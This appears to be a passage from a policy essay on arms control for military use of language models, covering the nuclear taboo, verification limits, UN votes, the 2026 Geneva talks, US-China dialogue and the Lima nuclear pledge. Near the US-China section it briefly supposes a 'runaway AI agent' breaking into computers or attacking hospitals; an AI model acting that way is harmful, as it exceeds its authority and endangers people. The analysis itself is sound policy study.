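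Fear of reprisal doesn't explain every case of restraint. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald examines why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, including the United States in Korea and Vietnam, where the enemy on the battlefield had none. She argues that protest movements and non-nuclear states helped build a norm against using nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. In time, American leaders stopped thinking of the bomb as just another weapon and came to regard its use as something a civilised country doesn't do.

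The norm may be weaker than she thinks. In a 2013 survey experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, many Americans supported a nuclear strike when it was expected to work better than a conventional one. The taboo also applies only to using nuclear weapons, since the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Still, if she is right, states can keep something very powerful ready for decades without using it. A military with a frontier model on its servers would need the same kind of restraint.

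### Commercial models against the six conditions

The perceived military value of commercial models makes an agreement to abstain harder to reach. A month before ChatGPT appeared, Scharre and Lamberth warned that belief in AI as a "game-changing" technology would make states reluctant to restrict it, and that restrictions would be harder to agree on once armed forces had built AI into their operations. The Pentagon has since done so with Maven. By 1939, generals had learned from experience that gas was of little use, but those who watched the Iran war probably concluded that AI is very useful, whether or not the software deserved the credit.

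Language models also do not inspire the horror that helped to stigmatise poison gas, because they do not wound anyone directly. The attack on the school in Minab appalled people, but the weapon was a cruise missile, and officials still disagree about how much the software contributed. Many voters use similar models at work every day. A taboo of the kind Tannenwald describes would probably need an event that people could clearly blame on a model.

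Scharre and Lamberth question how clear a ban could be, comparing a promise of "no AI" in war to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) likewise predicts that broad bans on military AI would fail because the technology has so many uses. Even with a narrower rule, such as "no language models in targeting", officers would soon have to decide whether it covers translating an intercepted call that reveals a target, or summarising a file on a building already on the target list.

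The condition about compliance has received less attention, and the history of submarines suggests it may be the hardest to meet. Many proposals would let a model suggest targets if a person properly checks each one. But proper checking uses up much of the time the software saves, as calculated earlier. A commander under attack would be tempted to rush the checks, just as submarine captains were tempted to ignore orders to surface before attacking. The rule might formally remain in force while the checks shrank to a few seconds.

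The number of states needed is more favourable to an agreement. Almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a deal between those two governments would cover most of the supply. But it could not recall the open-weight models that other armed forces have already downloaded.

### What an inspector would have to see

Suppose two states agree that their armed forces may use language models for logistics but not to rank targets. The same model on the same chips could write a report on spare parts for trucks and, minutes later, rank a list of targets. Only the text that users typed would differ. An inspector can prove a violation of a missile ban by finding a banned missile, but finding the model in a military data centre would not prove a violation, because the agreement allows the state to have it.

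The inspector would therefore have to read the requests. Suppose a headquarters ranks 1,000 targets, using 5,000 tokens for each, or 5 million in total. By the Pentagon's figures, Maven handled 20 billion tokens on its busiest day of the Iran war, so the ranking would account for one in every 4,000. If all requests are about the same length, an inspector would have to read about 12,000 chosen at random for a 95% chance of seeing a forbidden one. No military would show a rival 12,000 of its secret requests, and the inspector might miss the forbidden one anyway, for the same reasons that OpenAI's classifiers might miss a breach of its contract.

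A state that wanted to cheat could also use a different computer. If a server with eight chips handles 1,000 tokens a second (real speeds vary a lot), it could rank all 1,000 targets in under an hour and a half. The inspectors would have to be sure that no such server existed anywhere in the country.

Biology poses a similar problem because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. That may be one reason the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. Without them, the Soviet Union was able to run a secret weapons programme after joining the treaty.

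Scharre and Lamberth discuss several ways around the problem, including monitoring computing. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that a large training run is hard to hide. Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the training run the owner had declared. Such methods could support a limit on training stronger models, but they couldn't show what a military does with a model that already exists. A limit on training would also restrict civilian companies as much as armies, so governments that count on those companies for economic growth would find it much harder to accept than a rule about weapons.

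Another approach is to inspect particular weapons, for example by examining a drone's sensors and computer and watching how it behaves in a test. But a missile that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that doesn't, and the owner could install different software as soon as the inspectors left. Continuous monitoring of the software, or functions built into the chip, might one day prevent such a change.

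States could also ban a whole class of weapon that they can see, whatever software it runs. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. Cold War treaties similarly banned certain missiles whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. But armies now rely so heavily on small drones that they are unlikely to give them all up to get rid of the autonomous ones.

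| Measure | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and large data centres | Preparations to train a new frontier model | Military use of an existing model |
| Snapshots from chips during training | A training run that differs from the declared one | Hidden chips, and all later use |
| Inspecting military data centres | Which models are installed | What the models are used for |
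| Reading a sample of requests | Some forbidden uses on the inspected servers | Disguised requests, and use on other servers |
| Inspecting weapons | Sensors, computers and behaviour on the day | Later updates, and planning done elsewhere |
| Banning a visible class of weapon | Production or deployment of that weapon | AI in other weapons and in headquarters |
| Rules on behaviour, such as how crewless ships approach other ships | Dangerous conduct in the open | Anything that happens inside a headquarters |

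Every measure in the table misses much of what commercial models do for armed forces, because that work takes place inside headquarters. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nuclear verification has a history of more than 50 years and over a dozen agreements. AI verification is much newer and could still improve. For now, if a state promised to keep language models out of targeting, its rivals would have to trust it.

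### Declarations, summits and votes

Most existing agreements on military AI ask states to use it responsibly rather than abstain from using it. The United States launched the main one, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. The declaration, which isn't legally binding, calls for testing, senior oversight of high-risk uses and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left that out.

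A series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support from the great powers. The United States and China both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the next document, in Seoul in 2024. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a list of principles, and that the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

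At the United Nations, by contrast, large majorities have voted for limits year after year. Members usually vote first in the First Committee, where they all discuss disarmament, and then in the full General Assembly. The figures below come from United Nations records for 2024 and 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*.

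| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Not reported |
| Military AI in general | General Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
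| AI in nuclear command | First Committee, autumn 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| AI in nuclear command | General Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The size of the majorities matters less than which states voted against. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons, but by October 2026 the United States and Israel had joined them. The United States also voted against the resolution on military AI in general, which did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation said that resolution might lead towards a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, but its vote committed it to little because the text restricted nothing.

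### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have held talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members held a review conference in Geneva from November 16. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a group of government experts had already agreed on "elements for an instrument", and campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to turn these into a binding treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

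About 100 countries supported binding rules on killer robots, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Russia also disputed the rules of procedure, forcing the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Members eventually gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

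The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. Members agreed for the first time to draft an instrument. If Scharre and Lamberth are right that an agreement's legal status has little bearing on its success, the argument over the word "binding" may matter less than whether the text draws a clear line and whether the states that make the weapons accept it.

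Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the convention, as happened with land mines. In 1995 only 14 countries at the convention's conference supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited states to separate negotiations, and 122 signed a treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty could stigmatize autonomous weapons, but it would leave out the countries whose choices matter most here.

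Even if every state signed a treaty from the Geneva talks, it would not restrict most military uses of commercial models, because the talks cover only autonomous weapons. They leave out decision support, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does too.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to begin a dialogue on AI. At their next summit, in September, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, pointed out that the White House hadn't said when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what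 information the two sides would share.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports analysts' views on what the channel might do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes it less willing to accept limits.

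In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. No public report seems to confirm that the November round of talks took place. Suppliers also show distrust. Caroline Zier of OpenAI, a former Pentagon official, told a conference that month to be "very aware" of what information the US could expect in return for its own, Broadband Breakfast reported.

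None of this requires either country to give up a military use of AI. A warning channel could still prevent a disaster, because a government has less reason to retaliate for an attack on its hospitals if it learns that a runaway AI agent was responsible. The channel would reduce the harm from accidents but not the pressure to adopt the models, and it might even encourage adoption by making it safer.

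### The pledge on nuclear weapons

The clearest promise to keep AI out of a military job came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The agreement includes no inspections or penalties, and Scharre and Lamberth note that a rival couldn't observe a breach of such a rule. Yet it was probably the easiest promise about military AI the two countries could have made.

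The promise meets most of the other conditions. The line is clear because it concerns a single decision that very few people have the power to make. The public fears no use of AI more, and few states have nuclear weapons. Most importantly, the promise required giving up almost nothing. The United States already had such a rule, and few leaders would want to give a machine the power to destroy their own country. In the earlier game, abstaining is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so a state doesn't need to verify that its rival is abstaining too.

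Not every state shares this preference, though. A state that fears that a first strike could kill its leaders has some reason to automate retaliation. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system for this, known in the West as the Dead Hand. By most accounts, it left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

The same governments were much more cautious about a broader promise. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. All the nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS. In the First Committee, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain and France. China didn't vote against it, so it presumably abstained. The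 Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

Their reluctance may partly reflect a general dislike of letting other countries vote on their arsenals. But a strong model would also be useful in the wider systems, for tasks such as sorting warning data, drafting options and planning strikes. The Lima promise does not rule out any of these uses. A model could analyze the radar data, conclude that an attack is under way and recommend one of three responses, and a president who accepted the recommendation two minutes later would still have kept the promise.

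The pledge is therefore not proof that rivals can agree to give up useful AI. A harder test would be a promise not to let AI agents break into the other side's nuclear command systems. Both countries would be safer if neither did it, since an intrusion could look like the start of an attack. But whoever got in first might be able to disable the other's weapons in a war, so each side would want proof that the other was complying. Cyber operations are among the hardest military activities to inspect.
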